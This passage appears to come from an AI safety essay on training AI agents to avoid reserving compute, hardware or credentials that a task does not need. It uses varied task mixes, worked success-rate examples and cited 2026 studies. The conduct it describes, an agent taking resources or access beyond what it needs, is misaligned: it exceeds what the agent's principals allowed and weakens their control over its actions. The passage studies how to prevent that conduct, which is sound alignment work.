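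A useless resource must therefore look like something an agent would find in ordinary work. A spare GPU on a shared cluster is more realistic than a button labeled "extra compute". Kutasov and colleagues used a simple method to add some variety to training conversations about harmful requests: they included descriptions of tools that were never useful. Together with more varied instructions, this made the model improve somewhat faster on their tests. Resource training could similarly include irrelevant accounts and machines in many tasks, as long as taking them sometimes had a downside.

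Too many harmful tasks could instead teach an agent to avoid the resource altogether. If the GPU helps in 20% of tasks and does harm in 40%, always reserving it gives a success rate of 48%, compared with 50% for never reserving it. Checking first would give 55%, but an agent that hasn't yet learned to check may stop reserving the GPU before it does. Training could not then easily restore the useful behavior. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that training can't increase a trait that appears in none of the model's attempts. The developer could avoid this by first having the model imitate examples of checking, then training it on the varied mix.

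Overcorrecting on purpose may sometimes be worthwhile. In *Training for Alignment*, Gao and Wolitzky (2026) model an agent whose preferences shift to fit the actions its trainer prescribes but still partly reflect its original preferences. In their basic model, the best training overcorrects. For example, a trainer who wants an agent to reserve two GPUs instead of four might prescribe one in the training tasks, so that the agent's preferences move further in the right direction on other tasks. Under more pessimistic assumptions about how preferences respond, undercorrecting or not training at all can be better. Their model represents preferences much more simply than a language model would, but it shows that a penalty can affect tasks the developer never trained on.

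All this variation takes work and compute. Six resources with three possible effects each give 3<sup>6</sup>, or 729, combinations for a single task. A developer could choose combinations at random instead of building them all. Attempts at these tasks would also train the agent's ordinary skills, though long tasks would still take a lot of compute.

To avoid wasting that compute, a developer could track during training how often the agent takes resources it doesn't need. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework could help show whether the varied tasks were reducing needless reservations or whether another part of training was reinforcing them.

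### Supplying the resource instead

A simpler option is to give the agent a suitable amount of compute at the start of each task. In the varied mix above, supplying the second GPU on exactly the tasks where it helps would give a success rate of 62%, one percentage point higher than having the agent check, because the agent would not have to run the trial. GRPO would also have no GPU reservations to reinforce. For hardware and credentials, which developers already control, this usually takes less work and is safer than building tasks in which the resource does harm.

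Supplying a resource does not correct a habit the agent already has. A model may have learned, by imitating another model's episodes, to reserve spare hardware, and reinforcement learning can't correct this if the model never gets the chance to do it. Removing the suspect episodes from the imitation data may not be enough either. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that filtering often failed to remove unwanted traits from Gemini. For two of these traits, dropping a small set of prompts did not work, but replacing the responses to those prompts with another model's did. Adding examples in which an agent declines a spare GPU may therefore work better than only removing examples in which it takes one.

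A developer also cannot supply everything in advance, because an agent in use will sometimes have to ask for more compute or access. Developers can combine the two approaches by having the environment supply hardware and credentials in most tasks and leaving the agent to decide in a smaller, varied set.
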